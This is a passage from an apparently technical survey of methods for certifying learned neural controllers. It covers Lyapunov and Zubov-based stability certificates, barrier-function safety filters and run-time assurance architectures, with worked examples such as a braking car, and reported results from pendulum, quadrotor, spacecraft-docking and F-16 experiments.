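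*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) later reported a mistake in the published code for another of the experiments, a vehicle following a circular path. A vehicle on a circle has to keep its wheels turned, but the code set the steering to zero whenever the error was zero. The vehicle could not stay on its path, so the claim that it converges there was unsound. None of the three terms in the loss checks whether the target is an equilibrium. Li and colleagues now build that requirement into the policy's formula.

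Later work has mostly sped up the search for counterexamples. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) obtained them from a verifier based on mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). The method either added them to the training set or trained directly against the worst violation. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) avoids such computationally intensive verifiers during training and uses projected gradient descent, which starts from random states and moves them step by step towards larger violations. This search is fast but can miss violations, so a proof needs a verifier at the end.

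### Reading the certified region from a level set

Suppose the verifier has proved that V falls throughout a region X. The certified region must also be invariant, so it is usually smaller than X. Researchers normally take the largest sublevel set, {x : V(x) ≤ c}, that fits inside X, since a trajectory cannot leave it unless V rises.

The shape of V determines how much of X the certificate covers. For example, a verifier might check V = x² for the closed loop x' = 0.5x only between −0.9 and 0.4. The largest level set that fits runs from −0.4 to 0.4. It leaves out everything from −0.9 to −0.4, although the system settles from there without leaving the checked interval. A lopsided V, equal to x² for negative x and (81/16)x² for positive x, is 0.81 at both ends, so its level set at that value covers the whole interval.

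With two state variables, the level sets of a quadratic Lyapunov function are ellipses, but the true region of attraction may have a very different shape. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, used a neural network as V to reduce this mismatch for a fixed policy. They labelled sampled states as safe or unsafe and trained V so that one of its level sets separated the two groups.

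A system that moves in discrete steps could also jump over the edge of X. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) prevent this by drawing a larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step. They compute the smallest value c* that V takes between the two boxes, and certify only states in X with V below c*. A jump from a certified state out of X would raise V to at least c*, which the Lyapunov condition rules out.

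### Networks that are positive by construction

Two of the three conditions on V do not depend on the dynamics: V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A suitable network satisfies both whatever its weights, which leaves only the decrease condition to train and prove. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's main candidate, which they call a PLNet, is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that multiplies the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

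(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²,

so V is positive everywhere except at zero.

Training had three phases. The policy was first trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, then the candidate Lyapunov function V was trained to decrease under that policy, and finally both were trained together. Every ten rounds, projected gradient descent searched for new counterexamples. A mixed-integer verifier then tried to prove the decrease condition across the training box. If it failed, its counterexamples went back into training. If it succeeded, it expanded the verified region by checking successive rings outside the box, without retraining, until one failed.

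Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested the method on a pendulum and on a vehicle tracking a circular path, each with two state variables. They compared PLNets with ordinary networks, convex networks and a quadratic V = xᵀPx, for which they trained only the policy. The table gives certified areas averaged over five runs and, for convex networks, includes only the version that did better on the pendulum.

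| Form of V | Pendulum: initial | Pendulum: expanded | Path tracking: initial | Path tracking: expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum, where every run passed verification on the first attempt, while the ordinary network needed about five attempts on average. In path tracking, the PLNet was slightly ahead inside the training box, but after expansion the quadratic certified more than twice the PLNet's area. The quadratic also took less than half the total time (73 seconds against 156).

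The reason is that the decrease condition held further out for the quadratic, whose verified box extended on average to 6.4 in each variable, compared with 4.0 for the PLNet. Training shapes a neural V only where there are samples, so V need not decrease beyond them, whereas a quadratic has the same form everywhere. Ledesma Martin and Pauli conclude that the quadratic generalises better outside the training region on this system.

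Even the PLNet's advantage on the pendulum seems to come partly from its restrictions. The two bounds on V imply that if the verified box extends to d in each variable, the certified region contains every circle around the target with a radius below dμ/ν. A smaller ratio ν/μ therefore makes the level sets rounder. With μ fixed at 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the expanded area on the pendulum from 232 to 1,511, in one run per setting. The tightest bounds gave the best result, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn that bounds that are too tight can make training fail.

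Other designs rule out other failures. If V has a flat point away from the target, where all its slopes are zero, then dV/dt is also zero there and the decrease condition fails. *PolarNet* (2026) presents a network that can have only one flat point. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, add a quadratic term to a network and choose it so that V provably decreases near the target. Most methods leave this neighbourhood out of the proof because V changes so little there that numerical errors can hide the sign of the change. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proofs also leave it out, so they can show that the system ends up near the target but not that it converges to it.

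Bechihi and Kapnopoulos also changed the training loss to count the grid points in the region they could certify. A point counts only if V falls at every grid point where V is equally low or lower. Training thus enlarges the level set directly, instead of reducing violations across a box and then taking whatever level set fits.

### Zubov's equation and the choice of training states

An ordinary Lyapunov function certifies some part of the region of attraction. Vladimir Zubov found a stricter equation whose solution marks out all of it. The function W must be zero at the target, lie between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approach 1 at its boundary, and satisfy

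dW/dt = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target.

Take the system dx/dt = −x + x³. From 0.9 the state moves towards zero, and from 1.1 it moves away. Trying W = x² gives

dW/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, which are exactly the ends of the region of attraction. Such closed-form solutions are rare: according to *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Characterizing System Stability* (2025), researchers have found them for only a limited number of systems.

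Li and colleagues train a network to approximate the solution, using the fact that one solution is

W(x) = tanh(a∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖^p dt),

where a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up how far the state is from the target and for how long. If the trajectory never arrives, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Simulating every trajectory to its end would be slow, so they simulate a short stretch, often 50 steps of a thousandth of a second, and use the network's current estimate of W for the rest.

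Li and colleagues also use the current estimate of the region to choose training states, taking one batch from inside it and another from where V is close to 1. They use both because samples from inside alone would give no signal to enlarge the region, and samples from outside alone could make it collapse. Random sampling fails in higher dimensions because the region fills so little of the box. For the cart-pole, the region ended up filling less than 1 per cent of the box.

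During training, the program periodically simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to include the furthest states reached by those that converge. For the cart-pole, the box grew from 0.4 in each direction for all four variables to between 3.6 and 13.2. A second stage then searches for counterexamples and trains on them.

Both stages were necessary. When the first stage was omitted or used random sampling, no run on the cart-pole or on a planar quadrotor passed any check. With only the first stage, the sampled trajectories always converged, but every run failed both the formal proof and the gradient search for counterexamples. A policy can therefore work in simulation even though its certificate is wrong at some states.

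The next table compares the resulting volumes with the best average among three earlier methods. For the systems where Li and colleagues could prove the whole result, it also gives verification times for dReal and for their extension of α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier.

| System (state variables) | Best earlier volume | Li and colleagues | Gain | Kind of check | dReal / α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
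| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9× | proof | 39,265 s / 3.9 s (10,000×) |
| Double integrator (2) | 130.3 | 302.5 | 2.3× | proof | 359 s / 3.0 s (120×) |
| Pendulum, strong motor (2) | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | 6.0× | proof | 1,480 s / 3.6 s (406×) |
| Pendulum, weak motor (2) | 306.3 | 1,169.2 | 3.8× | proof | 1,709 s / 3.9 s (434×) |
| Path tracking, wide steering (2) | 24.1 | 122.0 | 5.1× | proof | 114 s / 3.8 s (30×) |
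| Path tracking, narrow steering (2) | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0× | proof | 142 s / 3.7 s (39×) |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.93 | 306.1 | 330× | proof | no result / 76,443 s |
| Planar aircraft (6) | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383× | search | – |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 44.5 | 6.64 million | 149,000× | search | – |
| Ducted fan (6) | none | 43,100 | – | search | – |
| Quadrotor in 3D (12) | none | 1.17 billion | – | simulation | – |

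The abstract reports gains of 5 to 150,000 times, but the proved gains range from 2.3 to 330 times. The figure for the planar quadrotor is based on a search that found no counterexample. Li and colleagues proved only that this quadrotor's trajectories never leave a smaller level set, which does not show that they settle. That proof took 58 hours. For the 12-variable quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples, and the evidence is a million simulated trajectories that all converged.

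Comparing volumes also exaggerates progress more as the number of variables grows. A 149,000-fold gain in six dimensions makes the region about 7.3 times as wide in each direction, while the pendulum's sixfold gain makes it 2.4 times as wide. The earlier figure for the cart-pole came from the only successful run of five, and the three earlier methods were designed for models that move in discrete steps. Still, the new method succeeded in every run on every system, by the checking standard shown in the table.

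The proofs again exclude a small core around the target, which makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified region in each case. Li and colleagues choose a level set of V as the core and prove that every trajectory from the certified region enters it in finite time and stays there.

### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a function that resembles V, called a value function, which estimates the total future reward or cost from each state. Under a good policy, the remaining cost should fall as the system nears its target. But the algorithms usually discount future costs, multiplying the cost k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1, and the discounted total does not have to fall.

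Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, study how to turn it into a certificate. Their first example is the system x' = 2x + u, with a cost of x² + u² at each step. The lowest discounted cost has the form J(x) = px². Choosing u to minimise x² + u² + γp(2x + u)² gives

x' = 2x/(1 + γp), with p = 1 + 4γp/(1 + γp).

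The error shrinks if γp is above 1. At γp = 1 the second equation gives p = 3, so the threshold is γ = 1/3. With γ = 0.3 the policy gives too little weight to the future, and the error grows by 8 per cent each step. With γ = 0.5 it shrinks by 28 per cent each step.

A certificate from earlier work, which requires a decrease at every single step, needs a much larger γ. Since J(x) = x² + u² + γJ(x'), the change in one step is

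J(x') − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − (x² + u²))/γ.

The test avoids solving for the discounted J by replacing J(x) with the larger undiscounted cost, 4.236x², and (x² + u²)/γ with the smaller x². It then requires 4.236(1 − γ)/γ < 1, or γ > 0.809. Long and colleagues report that a two-step version lowers the requirement to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

The example is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest. J is a multiple of x², so it falls at every step whenever the error shrinks, and an ordinary Lyapunov function exists for every γ above 1/3. The gap comes from the crude bounds in the test. The two-step theorem also contains an error as printed. The final bound divides by a quantity that the theorem's inequalities do not limit from above. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8 on the two steps, γ = 0.2 would satisfy the inequalities, even though the error then grows by 38 per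 cent per step.

The general multi-step condition does not depend on that theorem. It requires

(1/M)(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) < V(x₀),

where x₁ to x_M are the next M states and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1. If V were at least V(x₀) at all M states, the left side could not be smaller than V(x₀). So V must be lower at one of them, and the argument can start again from there.

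A system with two variables shows the benefit. Let y' = 2z and z' = 0.2y, with V = y² + z². From the state (0, 1), the system moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.4), so V goes from 1 to 4 and then to 0.16. The one-step condition fails because V rises on the first step. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the two-step average is 0.928, which is below 1, and the two-step condition holds at every other state too. Unlike the one-step condition, however, it does not guarantee that the set V ≤ 1 is invariant, and here the trajectory leaves that set before coming back.

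Long and colleagues applied this condition to existing policies for swinging up a pendulum and a cart-pole. The pendulum's motor could supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth to gain momentum. They added a learned correction to each policy's value function and trained a second network to choose the weights over 15 or 20 steps. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all 1,000,000 for the cart-pole.

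These tests are not proofs. A million random samples would have about an 89 per cent chance of missing a flaw as rare as the one König and colleagues found in a decision tree. *MSACL* (2025), which builds a multi-step Lyapunov condition into reinforcement learning, likewise describes its certificates as empirical approximations without strict guarantees.

The formal proofs in Long and colleagues' paper concern other policies, which they trained jointly with V and with fixed weights. The networks were small, with at most four layers of eight units for the policy, and α,β-CROWN checked them. The certified volumes were:

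| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Path tracking | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

Using three steps more than doubled the region for the pendulum but enlarged it by only about 10 per cent for the other two systems. The proofs also took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states. This pendulum was much easier to control than the one in the swing-up task, with a motor about eight times as strong as gravity requires. Nobody has yet proved the swing-up policies stable by this method. Long and colleagues say existing tools make it difficult to verify such policies together with learned weights and certificates.

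Choosing the region well may matter more than relaxing the condition. Long and colleagues verified the pendulum in a fixed box with an area of 576. Li and colleagues used an expanding box and certified an area of 2,946 with the ordinary condition, for a pendulum with the same ratio of motor torque to gravity. The comparison is rough because one model uses discrete time and the other continuous time.

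### What a stability proof leaves out

A system can do damage before it settles, as in the earlier example with the wall. Chang and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov conditions alone let a system move arbitrarily far away before it returns. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) adds obstacles to Zubov's equation, so that a single function can certify both that the system converges and that it avoids the obstacles.

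Proving that a system converges also doesn't limit how long it takes. With u = −1.001x, the example system settles, but the error takes 693 steps to halve. To limit the time, the condition must set a minimum rate of decrease, such as requiring V to fall by at least a fraction κ at each step.

Many tasks have no resting point. A running robot should keep running, and a delivery vehicle gets a new destination when it reaches the old one. Path tracking still fits the theory because the state measures the vehicle's distance and angle from the path, and these errors go to zero while the vehicle keeps moving. This works when someone can define an error that should go to zero, and it gets harder when the target is a set of states. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), a study of path following, cites the initial estimate of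 a region of attraction for such sets as an open problem. It provides an inner region verified by interval arithmetic and a surrounding one tested only on samples.

Barbara and colleagues prove contraction for their Youla policies. This property is defined by comparing trajectories with one another, so it requires no fixed target. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) lists contraction metrics, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions as kinds of certificate. But a system is still contracting if all its trajectories converge to the same bad behaviour.

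The proof does not cover states outside the certified region, from which the system may or may not settle. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, with a certificate that dReal verified. V also falls at many states beyond the largest level set that the researchers could certify, so they infer that the true region of attraction is larger. This is plausible but unproven, because a trajectory passing through a state where V falls may later reach one where V rises. A machine can check whether the proof applies by computing V at its current state and comparing the result with c. If V is above c, the state is outside the certified region.

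## Barrier functions and safety filters: proving that a system stays out of danger

A barrier function can rule out dangerous states that a system might otherwise pass through before it settles. Engineers can prove the barrier condition for a fixed policy, much as they prove a Lyapunov condition. They can also enforce it while the system runs by correcting any action that would violate it, in which case the policy itself needs no proof.

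### The barrier condition in continuous time

For systems that move in steps, the barrier condition lets h shrink by at most a fixed fraction per step. For a system that moves continuously, it limits the rate at which h falls:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, the value of h may fall no faster than its own value per second. If h starts at 20, it is at least 7.4 after one second and at least 2.7 after two, and it never reaches zero.

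Ames and colleagues trace the idea to Nagumo's theorem from the 1940s, which states that a system stays in the set where h ≥ 0 exactly when h does not fall at the set's edge. A controller based on this theorem alone could wait until the last moment to act. Some later versions required that h never fall anywhere, so a car could never reduce its safety margin. The modern condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. On a closed and bounded set, under a mild assumption about h, if some policy can keep the system inside the set, then h satisfies this condition for some α.

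### A filter for a braking car

Take a car that drives towards a wall at speed v and distance d, with brakes that can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Full braking from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so

h = d − v²/10

is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Let a be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, which gives

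dh/dt = −v − va/5.

If h may fall no faster than its own value per second, this must be at least −h. Solving for a gives

a ≤ 5(h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s the limit works out as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter compares the policy's command with this limit. If the policy outputs 4 m/s² of braking at 50 m, the filter passes the command through unchanged. If it outputs 1 m/s², the filter raises the braking to 2.5 m/s². Even if the policy outputs full throttle all the way, the car slows down and creeps towards the wall without touching it.

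With several actuators, the filter looks for the permitted action u closest to the policy's proposal k(x):

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

In many models the action enters the dynamics linearly, as a does here. The condition is then a linear inequality in u, so a computer can solve the problem at every control step. With a single condition and no actuator limits, the solution has the same form as the projection formula of Donti and colleagues.

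The filter makes an unverified policy usable because the proof covers only the actions that reach the machine. The policy k does not appear in the inequality, so it can be a network of any size, or a person. The proof must show that every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one available action that meets the condition. This is easy to prove for the car, because h/v is never negative and so the filter never requires more than 5 m/s² of braking. When h is a neural network, the proof requires the methods in the next section.

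### What the filter relies on

The guarantee requires trusting the barrier, the model, the sensors and the fallback action instead of the policy. A mistake in any of them can make the same car crash.

Suppose an engineer writes h = d − v²/20, as if the brakes could deliver 10 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, this filter lets the car coast, although only immediate full braking would prevent a collision. Even with the correct formula, the filter brakes too little if a wet road reduces the braking limit to 4 m/s². The car now needs 50 m to stop, but at that distance the filter commands only 2.5 m/s². If a distance sensor reads 5 m too long, the filter commands 3.75 m/s² at a true distance of 40 m, which is also too little. The fallback, here the brakes, has to work when the filter uses it and must not create another danger. If a lorry is following closely, hard braking may cause a different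 collision, which h does not account for.

Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition offers some protection against noise and model errors. If these errors push the system slightly outside the safe set, h becomes negative, and the condition then requires h to increase. But this assumes that the actuators can supply enough force. At h = −1 and 20 m/s, the car would have to brake at 5.25 m/s², which it cannot do.

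A safety margin helps more. With h = d − 5 − v²/8, the filter allows for both the wet road and the sensor error, but it brakes earlier. At 60 m it requires braking at 3 m/s², while the original filter required none.

### Weak actuators and backup manoeuvres

The barrier for the car included the braking limit from the start. Encoding only the obvious requirement, d ≥ 0, would give h = d. The barrier condition for this h cannot select an action because the rate of change of d is −v, which does not contain the acceleration.

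One remedy is to apply the condition twice. Requiring d to fall no faster than its own value per second gives d − v ≥ 0. Applying the same rule to d − v gives

a ≤ d − 2v.

This keeps a car safe if its brakes are unlimited. But at 20 m/s, it requires 20 m/s² of braking when the car is 20 m from the wall. Worse, it requires no braking at 40 m, where a real car would need to brake fully at once.

Ames and colleagues describe a construction that begins with a backup manoeuvre instead. The barrier's value at a state is the lowest value that the requirement would reach if the manoeuvre started there:

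h(x) = the minimum of ρ along the backup trajectory from x,

where ρ is the quantity that must stay positive. For the car, ρ is the distance d and the manoeuvre is full braking, and the formula gives exactly d − v²/10. For more complicated machines there is rarely such a formula, so a computer has to simulate the manoeuvre from the current state. The usual filter also needs the slopes of h, and these become expensive to compute as the number of state variables grows.

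Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid computing the slopes by blending two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·(pilot's command) + λ·(backup command), with λ = e^(−b·h) for h ≥ 0,

where b is a positive constant. Far from danger λ is close to zero, and the pilot has almost full control. At h = 0 only the backup command remains, and it keeps the system inside the safe set by construction. Each simulation of the manoeuvre covers a limited time, so it must end in a smaller set where the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely.

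Singletary and colleagues tested the system, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet, in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet.

The g-force results were slightly worse. Guardrails kept the commanded force between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g. In the simplified eight-state model, the actual force can lag behind the command but cannot overshoot it, so the guarantee held for the model but failed slightly on the aircraft. This test also limited the command directly instead of using the blended filter. The flights show that a barrier filter can run on a fast aircraft while a pilot works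 against it, but they don't show that it can do so with a learned policy in the pilot's place.

### Conflicting constraints and deadlock

Suppose the lorry behind the car also gets a barrier function, which permits at most 2 m/s² of braking when the car is 50 m from the wall. At that distance, the wall's barrier function requires at least 2.5 m/s². The car can satisfy either condition alone but not both, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution.

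When a safety condition conflicts with a stability condition, Ames and colleagues relax the stability condition and penalise the violation, so that safety takes priority. This doesn't work when both conditions concern safety, because neither can be relaxed. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists such conflicts, and overly cautious behaviour near boundaries, among the field's open problems. Guardrails avoids the conflict by using one manoeuvre for all limits. It defines h as the minimum of the separate safety functions, so h is positive only where the same turn respects every limit. This guarantees a safe action but may exclude states from which a different manoeuvre would have been safe.

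A filter can also keep a system safe but prevent it from finishing its task. For example, suppose a robot can move in any direction and its policy heads straight for the goal. If a round obstacle lies exactly in between, the filter removes the forward motion, which is all the policy commands, so the robot stops. A robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle. But an oval obstacle six metres wide and two metres deep can trap even a robot that is slightly to one side, if the side facing away from the goal is four metres from it. The middle of that side is closer to the goal than the points next to it, so a robot that arrives near the middle slides back there and stays.

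*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows that a safety filter can keep a system from reaching its target, even when the policy alone would reach it from every starting point. The filter may add points where the system comes to rest, and some of them attract nearby trajectories. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit. All of these outcomes satisfy the safety proof.

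Switching between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections can cause instability too, even when the system is stable under either alone. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (Lawan, Carrasco and Su, 2026) gives a test that rules this out for linear systems with one constraint of a particular kind. It also constructs a policy that reaches its target and never triggers the filter, which suggests that a policy's design should account for the barrier from the start.

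### Barrier conditions as a trainable layer

A safety filter added after training corrects one action at a time, and the controller hasn't been trained to account for the effects of those corrections. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, describe such corrections as short-sighted. In their numerical experiments, controllers with a built-in safety layer performed better than those with a separate filter.

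BarrierNet, by Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), goes further and lets the network adjust the barrier condition itself. In the car example, replace α(h) = h with α(h) = ph for a positive number p. The limit becomes

a ≤ 5(ph/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, p = 0.5 requires 3.75 m/s² of braking, p = 1 requires 2.5 m/s² and p = 2 requires none. All three values require full braking at h = 0. p determines how early the car slows down, but any positive value keeps it from hitting the wall. A fixed p may be too cautious in some situations, so BarrierNet's network sets it from the current observations.

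The network also proposes an action, and the last layer solves the filter's optimisation problem to find the nearest permitted one. Gradients can pass through the solution, as they can through the trainable planners described earlier, so training the network to imitate a good controller adjusts both the proposed action and p. For requirements such as d ≥ 0, the layer applies the condition repeatedly, with a separate p each time.

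Xiao and colleagues prove that the layer guarantees safety as long as the values of p vary smoothly enough with the network's inputs. The proof assumes an exact dynamics model in which the action enters linearly. It also assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution, but does not show that one exists when actuators are limited. The twice-applied condition for the car, which corresponds to setting both values of p to 1, required four times the available braking at 20 m. *Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proposes an extension to systems in which the action enters nonlinearly.

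The theory also assumes that the action is updated continuously, but the layer recomputes it only at intervals. This affected one of Xiao and colleagues' simulations, in which cars merging from two roads had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. They trained ten BarrierNets to imitate an optimal controller that drives exactly at this limit, and the following time dipped slightly below 1.8 seconds. When the training examples came from a controller that kept clear of the limit, all ten stayed above it. Plain networks without the layer could violate the limit in both cases. BarrierNet took less than a hundredth of a second per decision, compared with 30 seconds for the optimal controller.

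In a second simulation, Xiao and colleagues trained a robot to drive around an obstacle with a radius of six metres, then enlarged the obstacle. The plain network followed its old path and collided. BarrierNet and a conventional filter both avoided the obstacle, and BarrierNet stayed closer to the path the demonstration controller would have taken. The robot stayed safe because somebody supplied the correct new radius to the barrier formula. The network did not learn to recognise the larger obstacle, since its inputs contained only the robot's state and the destination.

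### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

A certificate that a fixed policy is safe can replace the filter. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) train two neural networks together, a policy and a barrier function, and then use a solver to check whether the barrier meets its conditions. Their running example is a car following a straight line at constant speed, and the networks are small, with five hidden units in the policy and ten in the barrier. The learned policies usually stayed safe but could perform poorly in other ways, such as stability.

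A reach-while-avoid certificate requires the policy to reach a goal as well as stay safe. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a function V and three numbers, α > β and ε > 0 (here α is a number, not the function in the barrier condition). The conditions are:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
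- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- if V(x) ≤ β and x is not a goal state, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

If the system starts in a permitted state, V can never rise from β to α, so the system avoids every unsafe state. V is bounded below on the states considered, so it cannot keep falling by ε forever, and the system must reach the goal.

The one-variable system from the beginning, x' = 0.5x with a wall at −2, is a small example. Here the system starts between 0 and 3, and the goal is any error of at most 0.1. The Lyapunov function x² does not work because it is 9 at the furthest start and only 4 at the wall. The lopsided function V = x for positive errors and V = −2x for negative ones does work. It is at most 3 at the starts and at least 4 at the wall or beyond. It also halves at each step, so it falls by at least 0.05 per step until the system reaches the goal. The certificate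 therefore holds with β = 3, α = 4 and ε = 0.05. Under the policy u = −2.9x, which drove the system through the wall, V rises from 3 to 5.4 on the first step and the certificate fails.

Mandal and colleagues applied the method to a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft must reach a square 0.7 metres wide without exceeding a speed limit that falls to about 0.2 metres per second as it approaches.

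With ordinary reinforcement learning, most networks learned to dock but often did not learn to obey the speed limit. A network with two layers of 32 units docked in all 4,000 test runs but stayed within the limit in only 5 per cent of them. Mandal and colleagues therefore used counterexample-guided training for the policy and V, adding examples from around each counterexample.

The experiments used five sizes of starting region, with five attempts per size and 12 hours per attempt. An ordinary certificate succeeded once, for the smallest region. The next version fixed the certificate function V in advance at goal and unsafe states, so training only had to shape it elsewhere. It worked for starts up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, though only two of five attempts succeeded at that size. No attempt succeeded at 4 or 5 metres.

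A chain of certificates extended the range by splitting the trip into shorter journeys, each with its own proof. One policy has a proof that it can dock from within 3 metres. The policy for starts within 5 metres only has to bring the spacecraft safely into the region where the 3-metre policy's certificate applies. Further policies cover 7, 9 and 11 metres in the same way, and a simple program switches from each policy to the next as the spacecraft moves inwards.

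The five-stage chain took a little over nine hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each earlier stage. All five attempts at the final stage succeeded. The chain extends the distance but does not reduce the number of state variables that each proof must handle.

Mandal and colleagues also made the problem easier to verify it. The original benchmark starts 150 metres away and uses layers of 256 units, while their policies had layers of 20. Their proof also gives only a weak limit on docking time. They set ε to one ten-millionth, so reducing V by 1 could take ten million steps, although most of the networks in their simulations docked in 50 to 60 steps.

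*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) extends the approach to several connected systems. The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods still describes this kind of verification as hard to scale to larger policies, certificates and state dimensions.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers who cannot verify a complex controller can pair it with a simpler one they trust. This approach is called run-time assurance, and safety filters are one form of it. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, then a simple safe controller takes over. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such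 designs particularly where complete verification of a realistic learned system is still infeasible.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, distinguish three ways a safety system can intervene. A filter makes small corrections to the command. A switching system substitutes a planned safety manoeuvre and soon returns control. A latched system keeps the backup in control until the situation meets set criteria.

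*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, describes a neural network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The estimate guides the steering. Aviation software standards require evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Nobody can give that evidence for a network's weights, so the design limits the effect of a wrong estimate.

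Three monitors estimate the aircraft's position by conventional means: GPS, image processing that detects the painted line, and measurements of acceleration. A selector picks the most reliable estimate available. Another component uses that estimate to predict whether the aircraft will stray too far, then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. The engineers generated the decision logic from a formal specification, with a proof that it is correct.

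They tested the design with two deliberately bad networks. One was trained only on morning images and guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the other was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe both times. These tests cover only two planned failures, and the proof of the decision logic does not show that the position estimates are accurate. Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they can, because conventional methods can measure the same quantity as the network. A task that only a network can do would have no such independent check.

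The fallback is also unusually simple, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. A stopped aircraft is still a hazard on a runway, so the design tries to avoid unnecessary halts. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that is still at the minimum safe distance from the lead aircraft but is approaching too fast to avoid a collision. A monitor that checked only distance would intervene too late. Their plan for a flight test of a learned autopilot therefore included a barrier-based filter, a separate system of automatic cut-offs, and a human safety pilot.

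The backup controller may be too complex to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that uses checks while the system runs instead of requiring a proof of the backup controller in advance. In the paper's case study, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16 aircraft, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

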